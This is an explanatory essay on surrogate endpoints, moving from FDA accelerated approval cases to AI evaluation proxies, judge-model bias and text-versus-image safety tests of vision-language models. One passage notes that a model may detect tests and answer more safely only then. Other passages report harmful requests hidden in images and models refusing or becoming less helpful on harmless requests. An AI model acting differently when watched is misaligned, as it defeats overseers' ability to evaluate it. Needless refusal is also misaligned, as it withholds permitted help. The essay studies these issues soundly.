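The first three rows all concern HIV but use different measurements. A preventive drug has failed if someone who takes it develops HIV antibodies, whereas a treatment should remove the virus from the blood. For patients who have already taken many drugs, a treatment only has to lower the amount of virus by half a log unit, to about 32 percent of its earlier level, presumably because these patients have few other options.

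In the osteoporosis row, the FDA accepts bone density as a surrogate in men only after the drug has prevented new spinal fractures in postmenopausal women. Regulators then use the surrogate only to extend a proven benefit to another group of patients, which is much safer than using it to predict whether an untested drug will prevent fractures.

The FDA's table limits many surrogates to particular kinds of drug but lists some for any kind. Accepting a surrogate for any kind of drug is reasonable for blood pressure, because trials of many drugs have shown that lowering it prevents strokes. It is harder to defend for pathological complete response in breast cancer, which had a trial-level *R²* close to zero in the analysis that Buyse and colleagues discuss. However, the FDA accepts pathological complete response only for accelerated approval.

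The table doesn't give the evidence for each surrogate. A researcher quoted by the medical news site MDedge called this a missing "key column". Weir and Taylor point out that the surrogates on the list have not necessarily passed any formal statistical validation. The FDA says it leaves out surrogates that supported an accelerated approval if later trials failed to show the expected benefit. But the table still lists delivery before 37 weeks of pregnancy as a surrogate for progesterone-type drugs, even though one such drug, Makena, failed its confirmatory trial and is no longer on the market.

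### How accelerated approval works

The FDA introduced accelerated approval in 1992 in response to the AIDS epidemic, when patients were dying before the usual trials could finish. A company must show that its drug treats a serious condition, offers an advantage over existing treatments, and improves either a reasonably likely surrogate or an early clinical outcome, such as how long a patient can exercise. The FDA then lets the company sell the drug while it runs a *confirmatory trial* to see whether patients really benefit. If they do, the FDA converts the approval to a traditional one. Otherwise, it can ask the company to withdraw the drug or begin proceedings to force a withdrawal.

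The weak point is the confirmatory trial. Once doctors can prescribe a drug, patients have less reason to join a trial that might give them a placebo. The company can also earn money from the drug before the trial finishes. In 2022, federal inspectors found that 35 of 104 drugs with unfinished confirmatory trials were behind schedule, according to *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026), a review from an institute that assesses the value of drugs.

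Congress changed the law in December 2022 to let the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval, and withdraw drugs faster when trials fail. Companies must now report on their trials every 180 days instead of once a year. In draft guidance from December 2024, the FDA said it would not consider accelerated approval where an adequate confirmatory trial isn't feasible, according to RAPS, a society for people who work in drug regulation.

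In January 2025, the FDA issued a second draft guidance, *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025). Under the draft, a trial counts as under way if it has a realistic completion date, has begun enrolling patients, and is progressing fast enough to finish on time. Gibson Dunn's *FDA to Require Confirmatory Trials Be Underway Prior to Accelerated Approval* (2025) notes that the FDA only "generally intends" to require that a trial be under way before approval. Anbil's *Here's How FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway Has Evolved Since '24* (2026) reports that the agency had still not issued final guidance by May 2026.

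The FDA has already made such exceptions. Barth syndrome, a genetic disease that weakens the heart, affects fewer than 150 living Americans. The FDA refused to give Forzinity, a drug for the disease, traditional approval but suggested that the company use the strength of a knee muscle as a surrogate. It granted accelerated approval in September 2025, though the company did not have to start enrolling patients in a confirmatory trial until early 2026. More exceptions may follow, since the agency announced a plan in October 2026 to review rare disease drugs more flexibly (Jensen, 2026, *FDA ‘reset’ continues with new plan for reviewing rare disease drugs*).

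### HIV drugs and Avastin

Surrogates have worked well for HIV drugs. Antiviral drugs reached patients early through accelerated approval, and the amount of HIV RNA in the blood, or *viral load*, is now a validated surrogate that supports traditional approval. HIV causes the disease, so a drug that removes it from the blood is acting on the cause, whereas the extra heartbeats in CAST may have been only a sign of a damaged heart. Viral load doesn't measure a drug's side effects any better than a count of heartbeats did, but untreated HIV is so deadly that only a very dangerous side effect would cancel out the benefit.

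In 2008 the FDA gave Avastin accelerated approval for breast cancer that had spread, because the drug seemed to improve *progression-free survival*, the time until a patient's cancer gets worse or the patient dies. But none of four later trials showed that it helped patients live longer. Kaltenboeck and colleagues attribute this partly to deaths caused by the treatment. The FDA announced in late 2010 that it would withdraw approval for this use, and did so in late 2011 after the manufacturer appealed.

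Many of the people Kaltenboeck and colleagues interviewed consider Avastin a success for the pathway, because the later trials exposed the problem and the FDA acted on them. Still, the drug kept its FDA approval for breast cancer for more than three and a half years.

### How often do confirmatory trials succeed?

Friends of Cancer Research's *30+ Years of Accelerated Approval* counts 344 accelerated approvals between June 1992 and December 2024, treating each use of a drug separately. The FDA had converted 189 (55 percent) to traditional approval, 45 (13 percent) had been withdrawn, and 110 (32 percent) were still awaiting a result. Most of the 110 were recent, but 23 were more than about five years old.

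Among the 234 approvals with a result, 81 percent ended in conversion, though conversion doesn't always mean that patients live longer or feel better. If it did, this would be an impressive record for surrogates that only had to be reasonably likely to predict a benefit, and Friends of Cancer Research, which campaigns for the pathway, presents it as a success. But Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite a study of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017 for improving progression-free survival, and whose approvals the FDA later converted. A third had not been shown to improve either survival or quality of life.

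Those drugs may still work. In many cancer trials, patients in the control group can switch to the new drug when their disease gets worse, which makes a real difference in survival harder to detect. But the 81 percent figure partly measures how willing the FDA is to convert approvals, so it can't serve as an estimate of how often surrogates are right.

The FDA has become quicker to act on failures. It withdrew six accelerated approvals for cancer between 1999 and 2021 and has withdrawn 25 since, mostly by asking companies to withdraw them voluntarily. The average time from accelerated to full approval in cancer fell from 4.3 years in 1992–2013 to 2.3 years in 2014–2024, and the average time to withdrawal fell from 9.5 years to 3.2. These figures may overstate the improvement, because the slowest recent cases may not have finished yet. When companies fought withdrawal, the process took 11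 months for Avastin and 30 months for Makena, but seven months for Pepaxto, a blood cancer drug that the FDA withdrew under its new powers.

### Do cancer surrogates predict survival?

Weir and Taylor describe a survey of 194 cancer drug approvals that the FDA based on surrogates between 1992 and 2019. For 61 percent of the approvals, the survey found no documented correlation between the surrogate and deaths. The correlation was poor (0.7 or below) for 16 percent, medium for 2 percent and high (0.85 or above) for 5 percent. Studies disagreed about the remaining 17 percent.

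The 61 percent figure mostly reflects missing evidence, and some of those surrogates may be good. Still, a correlation of 0.7 corresponds to an *R²* of 0.49, so the surrogates in the poor group leave at least half of the variation unexplained. Germany's health technology agency, IQWiG, is much stricter. It considers a surrogate highly reliable only if the lower end of the 95 percent interval for *R²* is at least 0.72. Even the surrogate for HER2-positive breast cancer that Buyse and colleagues cite as a good example would narrowly miss this threshold, since its interval starts at 0.67.

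Another problem is that 105 of the 194 approvals were traditional, and traditional approval doesn't carry the same requirement for a confirmatory trial as accelerated approval. Under the FDA's own definitions, a surrogate should be validated before it supports traditional approval. The pattern has continued. RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* reports a *JAMA* study which found that most approvals of adult cancer drugs over the past two decades were regular approvals that used surrogates to extend a drug to new uses. The FDA never required a confirmatory trial for many cancer drugs, though critics of accelerated approval tend to focus on the trials that are late.

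Surrogates also seem to make treatments look better than they are. Weir and Taylor cite an analysis of 185 randomised trials in leading medical journals. Of the trials that used surrogates, 62 percent reported a benefit, compared with 37 percent of those that used outcomes that matter to patients. The effects in the surrogate trials were 28 to 48 percent larger on average. The two groups of trials tested different treatments, which may explain some of the gap. The size of the effect matters most to insurers and health services, which have to decide whether a drug is worth its price.

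### Is earlier access worth the risk?

The best argument for accelerated approval is that patients with fatal diseases can't wait for perfect evidence. Merck says its cancer drug Keytruda reached patients about three years sooner because of the pathway. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite an estimate that early access to cancer drugs had added 263,000 years of life across 911,000 patients by 2022. That is an average of about three and a half months per patient, though some probably gained years and others nothing.

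But patients may take an ineffective drug for years, with side effects that the original trials were too small to reveal. Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, warn that trials with surrogates tend to enrol fewer people and follow them for less time, so they often provide too little evidence about harms. Ocaliva, a drug for a rare liver disease, received accelerated approval in 2016. By 2024, trials had failed to show that it reduced deaths or liver transplants, and some patients had suffered serious liver injuries. A comparison with records of untreated patients looked more favourable, and the FDA left the drug on the market until 2025.

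The risk is greatest when a drug barely changes the surrogate. Exondys 51 treats Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a disease in which a lack of the protein dystrophin makes boys' muscles waste away. Key FDA staff thought a drug would need to raise dystrophin to at least 10 percent of the normal level to be reasonably likely to help. In trials of Exondys 51, the level stayed below 1 percent, but the FDA approved the drug in 2016. A decade later, its maker, Sarepta, still sells it and has not produced the confirmatory data the FDA required.

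Sarepta did finish a confirmatory trial of Elevidys, a gene therapy for the same disease. On a 34-point scale of movement, boys who received the therapy improved by 2.6 points and boys on placebo by 1.9, a difference that chance could easily explain. The FDA still converted the approval in 2024, partly because some secondary measures, such as the time a boy takes to stand up, looked better. Parents and patient groups argued that those improvements mattered to them. Anbil reports that three review teams and two senior officials had recommended against the decision. After patients died of liver failure in 2025, the FDA added its strongest safety warning and restricted the therapy to patients who can still walk.

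## How does surrogate theory apply to an AI evaluation?

In an AI evaluation, a change to the system corresponds to the drug, and the unchanged system corresponds to the placebo. The surrogate is the score on a proxy task, and the true endpoint is the target behaviour. Companies run *A/B tests* in place of clinical trials, randomly giving some users the new version and others the old one, and comparing the results.

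The patient's counterpart in an AI evaluation is harder to identify. Medical researchers measure the surrogate and the true outcome in the same person. An AI team usually scores its system on a fixed set of test tasks and measures the target behaviour in live users, so it never has both measurements for the same user or conversation. Schultzberg points out that the team therefore usually can't check Prentice's condition, which requires the treatment to affect the outcome only through the surrogate. Trial-level surrogacy doesn't have this problem, because it requires only the effect of each past change on the proxy score and on the target behaviour.

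### Four levels of validity

Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measurement to Meaning* that whether a test is valid depends on what someone wants to conclude from it. A high score on mathematical olympiad problems is reasonable evidence that a model can solve textbook algebra problems, but weak evidence that it reasons as well as a human expert. Schultzberg sorts the claims people make about AI tests into four levels.

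| Level | Claim | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Output | The grader marks individual answers correctly | Agreement with human graders |
| Cross-system | The test ranks different models correctly | Comparison with people's preferences |
| Unit | Within one experiment, the change affects users only through what the test measures | Both measurements on the same users |
| Trial | A change's effect on the score predicts its effect on the real outcome | A log of past changes, with both effects |

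Only an evaluation's performance at the trial level shows whether a team can release a change to users without an A/B test, and an evaluation that does well at one level may do badly at the next.

*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) had five AI models each judge 4,000 contests between pairs of systems, and compared their verdicts with human votes. Agreement on single contests was poor, with a median kappa of 0.217 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But when the verdicts were used to rank all nine systems, two of the judges put 34 of the 36 pairs in the same order as people did, because many of their errors averaged out. The worst judge ordered 15 pairs differently from people.

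Schultzberg also proves that neither unit-level nor trial-level surrogacy implies the other. Suppose every change to a support agent affects customers only by making its replies more detailed. The level of detail then satisfies Prentice's condition. But if detail helps customers with billing questions and confuses those who have lost a password, a rise in detail doesn't show whether a change was good. Conversely, a score may fail Prentice's condition because it is too noisy to capture what happened in any one conversation, even though each change's average effect on the score matches its average effect on the real outcome.

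### A rule for shipping changes

Schultzberg works through the customer-support agent example with invented numbers. The proxy is the share of sampled replies that a *judge model*, a language model that grades another model's answers, marks as resolving the customer's problem. The real outcome is the share of problems that stay solved. The company has a log of 200 past changes. Their true effects on the proxy average 0.5 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 2 points. Their true effects on the real outcome average 0.05 points, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. The true trial-level *R²* is 0.6.

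The company sees only estimates of these effects. Its test set is finite, which gives each proxy effect a standard error of 1 point, and each A/B test has a standard error of 0.3 points. The *reliability ratio* of a measurement is the share of its variation that comes from real differences between changes:

proxy: 2² / (2² + 1²) = 0.8

real outcome: 0.3² / (0.3² + 0.3²) = 0.5

Noise in either measurement makes the relationship look weaker, so the *R²* in the log is only 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24. A company that relied on this figure would badly underrate its proxy. The company knows roughly how noisy its estimates are, so it can subtract the noise from the observed variation and recover a figure close to 0.6. This correction is imprecise. In simulations with 200 changes, a true *R²* of 0.5 and as much noise as signal, the corrected estimates were typically off by about 0.17.

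Now suppose a new prompt raises the proxy score by *x* points. Under Schultzberg's model, the expected gain in solved problems is

0.05 + 0.093(*x* − 0.5) points,

and the true effect varies around this with a standard deviation of 0.22. If the company will accept a 10 percent risk that a shipped change does no good, *x* has to be at least 2.94. The expected gain is then 0.28 points, which is just far enough above zero. This is the surrogate threshold effect from medicine, with one difference: Schultzberg's 10 percent is the probability that this particular change fails to help. With no proxy result at all, that probability would be 43 percent.

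By the same reasoning, the company can reject any change that scores below −3.02, and it should A/B test everything in between. It would ship 14 percent of changes and reject 6 percent without a live test, so four out of five would still need one, even though the proxy explains 60 percent of the variation in real effects. Halving the noise in the proxy would lower the shipping threshold to 2.36 points, and raising *R²* to 0.9 would lower it to 1.85.

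Most shipped changes score well above the threshold, so only about 5 percent of them are mistakes. But that figure assumes the effects follow a normal distribution. In one of Schultzberg's simulations, one change in five came from a hidden group for which the proxy predicted poorly. The estimate of *R²* was still about right, but 26 percent of shipped changes were mistakes.

Since most changes will need a live test anyway, Spotify's *Better Experiments with LLM Evals* recommends using proxies to choose which changes to A/B test, then using the test results to check the proxies.

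### Two real logs

In *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues (2026) compared ten versions of a real support agent at the bank Nubank with an older system. The agent answers questions about card deliveries. Versions that failed fewer offline tests got better ratings from customers. The two best reduced the failure rate by 20 to 25 points and raised the customer rating by 37 points, while a version that barely changed the failure rate had little effect on the rating.

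The researchers conclude that their tests reliably predict results with customers, but this log can't support such a general claim. The versions built on one another, and later ones had new abilities, such as reissuing a lost card, that would improve almost any measure. Teams more often have to decide whether version 9 is better than version 8, and comparing both with a much weaker system doesn't help much.

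The team also used the test scores to drop unpromising versions before any customer saw them. Schultzberg shows that this kind of filtering can make the proxy look better than it is, even though a narrower range of scores might be expected to make it look worse. If a log contains only changes with above-average scores, the usual correction for noise may subtract more variation than is left, and a true *R²* of 0.6 can come out as 1.

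The evidence from GitHub's coding assistant is less encouraging. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) compares offline scores with A/B tests for 20 candidate versions in two phases of development. The rank correlation between one offline score and how often users dismissed suggestions had a 95 percent interval from −0.95 to −0.09 in one phase and from −0.92 to 0.34 in the other. Another relationship changed sign between the phases. The developers treat these results as hypotheses about particular outcomes and don't claim to have a validated way to rank candidates.

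### A judge that is less accurate on one version

A larger test set reduces noise, but it can't remove bias in the judge model. Suppose the old support agent gives good replies 63 percent of the time and the new one 65 percent. The judge correctly passes 90 percent of good replies and correctly fails 95 percent of bad ones, so it passes 0.90 × 63 + 0.05 × 37 = 58.55 percent of the old agent's replies. The table shows what happens if the judge passes a slightly smaller share of the new agent's good replies.

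| | Old agent | New agent | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies that are really good | 63% | 65% | +2.0 points |
| Replies passed by a judge that is equally accurate on both | 58.55% | 60.25% | +1.7 points |
| Replies passed by a judge that recognises only 87% of the new agent's good replies | 58.55% | 58.30% | −0.25 points |

A judge that is equally accurate on both versions shrinks every effect by 15 percent but leaves the sign and the *R²* unchanged. If its sensitivity differs by 3 points between the versions, however, a real gain appears as a loss. That judge still grades 91 percent of replies correctly, so a comparison with human graders would probably look reassuring. Grading more replies would reduce the random error but not this bias.

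A judge might go wrong in this way because the new version writes in a different style, or because models tend to favour their own text. Epidemiologists have known about the underlying problem since the 1950s. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) explains that a diagnostic test that is less accurate in one group than in another will bias a comparison between them, however accurate it is on average.

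The best remedy is to have people grade a sample of replies from both versions. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) shows why a team can go wrong if it instead corrects the new version's scores using the judge's error rates on the old one. The correction reverses the shrinkage but also enlarges the bias, so in the example the apparent loss grows from 0.25 to 0.29 points. If the team knows only that the judge's accuracy may differ by up to 3 points between versions, the true effect could be anything from −3.8 to +3.2 points.

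### Mixing different kinds of change

Combining every change a team has ever made gives a longer log and more precise estimates, but it can make a useless proxy look excellent. Suppose half the changes are small prompt edits, which lower both the proxy score and the real outcome by 3 units on average, and half are model upgrades, which raise both by 3. Within each group, the effects on each measure have a variance of 1, and the effect on the proxy is unrelated to the effect on the outcome, so the *R²* is zero.

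In the combined log, the difference between the groups adds 9 to the variance of each measure, bringing it to 10, and creates a covariance of 9. The *R²* is 9² / (10 × 10) = 0.81. The proxy only distinguishes prompt edits from upgrades here, and the team already knew which changes were upgrades.

In a more realistic simulation, Schultzberg combined two classes of changes, one with an *R²* of 0.72 and the other with an *R²* of 0.02. The combined *R²* was 0.27, which describes neither class. When the team applied the combined rule to the weaker class, 10.6 percent of shipped changes were mistakes, compared with a target of at most 5 percent. The correct threshold for that class was 13.5 points, high enough that every change would have gone to an A/B test.

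This is also why a test that ranks models well may be useless for judging a prompt edit. Strong models beat weak ones at nearly everything, so almost any test will correlate with user preferences across a wide enough range of models. Schultzberg therefore insists that teams define their intervention classes before they estimate *R²*, though each class may then contain too few changes to produce an estimate.

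### Random audits

Once a company ships changes on proxy results alone, it stops collecting the outcome data that justified relying on the proxy. In the support example, it would run A/B tests only on changes that score between −3.02 and 2.94. Suppose its engineers gradually learn to write prompts that raise the judge's scores without helping customers. Large proxy gains would no longer predict real ones, but the company would have no outcome data on the changes that produced them.

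Schultzberg simulated a breakdown of this kind, with 150 candidate changes in each period. From the seventh period on, pushing the true proxy effect beyond 2 points made the real outcome worse. The simulated company shipped about 19 changes per period, and about six of them (31 percent) did no good or did harm. A statistical monitor applied to the remaining A/B tests detected the problem in only 1.7 percent of simulations.

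The remedy is to A/B test a random sample of the shipped changes anyway. The sample must be random to represent everything the company ships. In the example, the sampled changes should improve the real outcome by 0.38 points on average, and a clear shortfall would show that the rule no longer works. When the simulated company audited 40 percent of its shipped changes this way, it detected the breakdown 96 percent of the time, typically within three or four periods.

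Before the breakdown, that audit rate is only about 5 percent of all candidate changes. The company can also release a change during the audit, as long as it keeps a few users on the old version. Confirmatory trials after accelerated approval serve the same purpose, but an AI company doesn't have to persuade anyone to risk getting a placebo.

### Two analyses of the same headlines

Between 2013 and 2015, the website Upworthy ran A/B tests that showed different visitors different headlines for the same article. The public archive contains 32,487 of these tests. Two analyses of it seem to reach opposite conclusions about whether a language model can stand in for readers.

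Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, asked GPT-4o-mini to predict the share of readers who would click on each headline, and averaged ten predictions. In the 417 tests they examined where one headline was a question and the other was not, real visitors clicked on the questions less often.

| Estimate | Effect of using a question (percentage points) | Share of the real effect |
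|---|---|---|
| Real visitors | −0.116 | 100% |
| Model's raw predictions | −0.045 | 39% |
| After linear calibration | −0.056 | 48% |
| After calibration with boosted trees | −0.072 | 62% |
| After calibration with a random forest | −0.079 | 68% |

*Calibration* here means using other tests in the archive to learn how predicted clicks relate to real ones, much as the surrogate index does with short-term outcomes. It needs the same two assumptions, surrogacy and comparability. The linear version, which assumes a straight-line relationship, missed the real effect by more than chance would explain. The two flexible methods came within sampling error of it, and Persson and colleagues say these methods close the gap. That is generous, because both estimates are still about a third too small. The data are consistent with full recovery of the effect, but also with a substantial shortfall.

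In the other analysis, Schultzberg asked the same model to rate how clearly each headline described what readers would get, and compared the ratings with clicks for 183 headline changes. After correction for noise, the *R²* was 0.023. The reliability ratios were 0.93 for the ratings and 0.74 for the clicks, so noise was not the main problem. At a 10 percent risk, a headline would have needed to gain 134 points on a 100-point scale to ship, so every change would have gone to an A/B test, as it should when a proxy is this weak.

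The results don't really conflict. The first analysis asked the model about clicks, while the second asked it about clarity, and a headline can attract clicks by being unclear. Schultzberg chose this mismatch to show that a precise measurement can still be a bad proxy. The analyses also estimated different things. Persson and colleagues estimated one average effect over 417 tests. A method can get that average right and still be wrong about many individual headlines, so their result does not show that an editor could use the model to choose between two headlines.

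Hut and Masoero (2026) come closer to testing that in *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?*. They had a language model play the part of real customers in 67 past marketing tests at Amazon. The simulation got the direction of the effect right 70 percent of the time. But it led to the same decision as the real test (launch, reject or undecided) only 41 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random guessing. One reason is that the simulated effects were much too large. The model's predictions for Upworthy were too small, so a team can't correct for a model's errors in advance by assuming they always go in the same direction.

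Headlines are also close to a best case. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* notes that the outcome is a simple click, the changes are short pieces of text, and models have been trained on much writing about what makes headlines engaging. The effect of a new price or page layout is harder to predict. The evidence is weakest for changes unlike any the company has tested before, which are often the ones whose effects it most wants to predict. Any calibration may also stop working when the provider updates the model.

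### Where the analogy strains

AI researchers have an advantage over doctors because they can give both versions of an AI system the same task and see which answers changed. If a system's answers are partly random, each version needs several runs. Hut and Masoero showed each of their simulated customers both versions of an advertisement, and their standard errors fell by a factor of about 2.4. Researchers can't do the same with real users, because each user can have a first conversation with only one version.

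However, researchers have far fewer independent cases. With ten unrelated changes and an observed correlation of 0.8, the 95 percent interval for the true correlation runs from about 0.34 to 0.95. Models are rarely unrelated, because they often share training data and methods, and one may be a modified copy of another. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), 32 models answered questions from three tests of language understanding. On 50 questions, all 32 models' answers differed from the human answer. If their errors had been independent, this should not have happened even once. Some of those questions may just have been hard or ambiguous, but the models still provide fewer than 32 independent pieces of evidence.

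Trial-level *R²* is also hard to estimate because many of the behaviours that matter most for safety are rare. Suppose a model does something harmful in 1 of every 10,000 conversations, and a change to its training halves that rate. An A/B test would need about 470,000 conversations with each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement, and it would supply only one data point for estimating *R²*. With 10,000 conversations per version, most tests would record one harmful event or none. If changes typically shifted the rate by half an event per 10,000 conversations, the reliability ratio would be about 0.14, and a true *R²* of 0.6 would appear as 0.09 or less. Correcting for noise helps little with so few events.

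Schultzberg's rule also limits only the probability that a change makes the average outcome worse, not how bad the worst outcomes can be. That may be acceptable when a mistake means slightly fewer solved support tickets, but not when it could mean a deleted database.

How people and systems behave can also depend on the test itself. Users adapt to a model, for instance by rewording their requests when its answers disappoint them. A fixed set of prompts leaves this out. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) explains that such a set therefore tests the model on different inputs from those it will receive in live use.

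The model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Similarly, patients in a drug trial who know they are taking the real drug may report feeling better, so researchers hide who gets the placebo. But a patient can't lower a count of extra heartbeats just by knowing that a monitor is recording them, whereas a model can give safer answers whenever it detects a test. If a new version detects tests more often than the old one, its score can improve while its behaviour in real use stays the same or gets worse. Adding more tests that are equally easy to recognise will not reveal the difference.

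## Can a written description stand in for an image?

A team that tests its household robot on written scenes assumes that the model would make the same choices if it saw those scenes. Yang and colleagues tested this assumption with the Moral Dilemma Simulation, which generates moral dilemmas as both text and pictures. A model might choose differently when shown a picture because the picture contains more detail than a short summary, or because the model processes pictures differently from words even when both contain the same facts.

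To separate these explanations, Yang and colleagues had each model describe the picture, copy out any words in it, and then decide from this caption alone. The *context gap* is the difference between the model's choices on the original text and on the caption, which reflects the extra detail. The *modality gap* is the difference between its choices on the caption and on the picture, which should reflect only the effect of seeing.

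### How pictures changed the choices

The full set has 84,240 samples. In 2,105 of them, only the number of people on each side varies, from sacrificing ten to save one to sacrificing one to save ten. Another 71,895 keep the two sides equal and vary one other feature at a time, such as age or profession. The remaining 10,240 vary several features of the classic trolley problem at once. Every picture has the dilemma written on it, and a model has to read that text to identify the choice. Yang and colleagues therefore had all six models transcribe the text, and the transcriptions were more than 95 percent similar to the original.

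When the dilemmas were presented as text, Llama-3.2-90B's probability of acting (sacrificing some people for others) rose from 0.1 at the worst ratio of lives saved to lives sacrificed to 0.6 at the best. When they were presented as pictures, the probability stayed between 0.30 and 0.35 at every ratio. A comparison of average rates could miss this difference completely, because the midpoint of 0.1 and 0.6 is 0.35, which is within the range for pictures. LLaVA-v1.6-34B nearly always acted when given pictures, even when that meant sacrificing ten people to save one.

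Most models followed the same pattern when choosing from captions as when choosing from text, so most of the change in how they weighed numbers is a modality gap. Other features show both gaps. In the table below, a negative number means the feature made the model less willing to act.

| Feature and model | Text | Caption | Picture | Context gap | Modality gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harming someone as a means to save others (Llama-3.2-90B) | −0.42 | −0.24 | +0.06 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
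| The decision-maker benefits (LLaVA-v1.6-34B) | −0.17 | −0.05 | +0.46 | 0.12 | 0.51 |

Having to use someone as a means cut Llama's odds of acting by about a third in text but made almost no difference in pictures. A personal benefit made LLaVA slightly less likely to act in text but raised its odds of acting by more than half in pictures.

Gemini-2.5-flash and the larger of two Qwen models were more consistent. But Gemini often refused to answer the text and caption versions and almost never refused the pictures, so a team that measured refusals on text would have badly overestimated how often it refused pictures.

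But the modality gap may have causes besides seeing the image. The models' captions may have left out relevant details. The models also had to read the dilemma from the picture, and a model that can transcribe text in an image may still give it less weight than typed text when making a decision. A fourth version, with the picture beside a typed dilemma, would have separated these effects. It would also have been closer to ordinary use, since people usually type their questions.

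### Newer models and photographs

Several of the six models, including GPT-4o-mini and LLaVA-v1.6, were already old when the study appeared in March 2026, and the pictures looked like scenes from a game. In *MTMCS-Bench*, Liu, Kim and colleagues (2026) used everyday photographs and newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. They wrote three-turn conversations in which a user has a harmful aim, paired each with a harmless version, and presented every conversation both with a photograph and as text only. With the photograph, the GPT and Claude models were more cautious in the harmful conversations and often less helpful in the harmless ones. This is roughly the opposite of what Yang and colleagues found.

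However, Liu and colleagues had a language model replace the details of each scene with generic categories, so the text versions were not faithful descriptions of the photographs. In one example, a question about which house behind a pine tree stands out becomes a question about what makes waterfront properties identifiable. The original sounds like someone choosing a target, while an estate agent could ask the generic version. The models may have been more cautious with the photographs only because the questions accompanying them were more specific.

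Noe, Suzuki and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Safety Evaluation of Vision-Language Models in Japanese*, matched image and text prompts much more closely. In the image version, a user shows a picture and asks about "this". In the text version, the user names the object instead. Five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Flash, answered up to 80 prompts in each form, and native speakers rated every answer for safety and usefulness.

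Averaged over all five models, about 11 percent of answers were unsafe whether the models received text or images. But the share of answers that were both safe and useful fell from about 67 percent with text to 48 percent with images. Noe and colleagues used McNemar's test to compare each model's paired answers. The test ignores pairs with the same verdict and checks whether the rest changed mostly in one direction. Gemini-3-Flash gave significantly more unsafe answers when it had the image. The other four models showed no significant change in safety, although 80 pairs are too few to rule out a moderate change.

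### Naming the hazard or leaving it out

One of the prompts asks whether to jump in front of a train. When the text named the train, all three open models clearly warned the user. When the prompt used "this" with a picture of a train instead, one model replied that the picture was only a still photograph, another said "impossible", and the third advised boarding from the platform. These three replies don't encourage the user to jump, but they wouldn't help someone at risk of suicide.

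The text version gave the models the most important fact, what the object was, so it tested only what they do once they know it. With images they first had to recognise the object, and in 38 answers they clearly failed to. Of those answers, 25 were safe but useless, 9 were unsafe, and 4 were safe and useful anyway. The unsafe share, 24 percent, is about twice the overall rate.

A caption can also fail by leaving out the hazard. *When Helpers Become Hazards* (Lou, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents 2,013 everyday questions with real photographs. In one, a user asks whether a potted plant improves the look of a room. The plant stands on an air conditioner, which could shake it off onto someone. A caption that mentioned only a plant in a living room would be accurate but would make the question harmless.

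Lou and colleagues gave three models the same questions with the photograph, with a caption in its place, or with neither. The table shows how often each model warned about a real danger.

| Model | Photograph | Caption | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 32.0% | 36.5% | 24.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 33.0% | 27.5% | 23.5% |
| InternVL2.5-8B-MPO | 28.5% | 18.5% | 22.0% |

Each figure is based on about 200 questions, so only InternVL's ten-point drop is clearly too large to be chance. Two earlier studies, ECSO and VLSBench, had found that models were safer with captions than with images. Lou and colleagues attribute the difference to the kind of hazard they tested, which often lay in fine details that captions missed.

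Lou and colleagues tested models on the same hazards in photographs and in plain-text multiple-choice questions. Representative models scored above 80 percent on the questions, so they mostly had the relevant safety knowledge. On the photographs, the best of 18 models warned of 57 percent of the dangers, and the average was 31 percent. Multiple-choice questions are easier than open ones, which must explain some of the gap, but a team relying on the text questions would have greatly overestimated how often its model would warn of a danger.

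It is hard to write a caption that neither points out the hazard nor leaves it out. A writer who knows about the hazard will probably mention it, so the model no longer has to notice it, while a writer who doesn't know may omit it.

### Does text show whether a model has become safer?

Text might still be good enough for ranking models or judging an upgrade. Shi, Shao and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on both in *Lingua-SafetyBench*. They gave 11 open models 100,440 harmful requests in ten languages, all with images. About half paired a harmful typed request with a harmless image. In the rest, the harm was mainly in the image, which was a picture, rendered text, or both.

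The models gave harmful answers to 47.18 percent of requests with the harm in the text and 32.25 percent of those with the harm in the image. The two sets contain different requests, so this gap doesn't measure the effect of moving the same request from text to image. But the seven model families rank in nearly the same order on both sets (rank correlation 0.89).

They differ much more on upgrades. The table gives the share of harmful answers for three generations of Qwen models, averaged over slightly different sizes.

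| Generation | Harm in the typed text | Harm in words shown as an image | Harm in a picture alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 69.8% | 43.6% | 21.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 55.2% | 42.4% | 22.7% |
| Qwen3-VL | 33.3% | 31.5% | 20.4% |

Over two upgrades, harmful answers fell by more than half when the harm was in the text, but by only one percentage point when it was in a picture alone. A team that tested only with text would have overestimated how much safer the new models were with pictures.

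One possible reason is that the older models failed to interpret many of the pictures. A model can't help with a harmful request it can't interpret, so the newer models' better vision may have cancelled out their better safety training. Shi and colleagues give a similar explanation for why requests with the harm in the image succeeded more often in English and Chinese. They think this is partly because models interpret images better in those languages.

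### Grading answers from captions

Captions have worked very well for a different job. Vision-language models often answer questions about images they were never shown, such as describing a colon when the image is blank. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) trained models to say that the image was missing or wrong. To measure the improvement, they had another model, GPT-5.5, judge whether each answer treated a blank or unrelated image as real evidence. The judge read a caption of at most twelve words, written by another model, instead of seeing the image.

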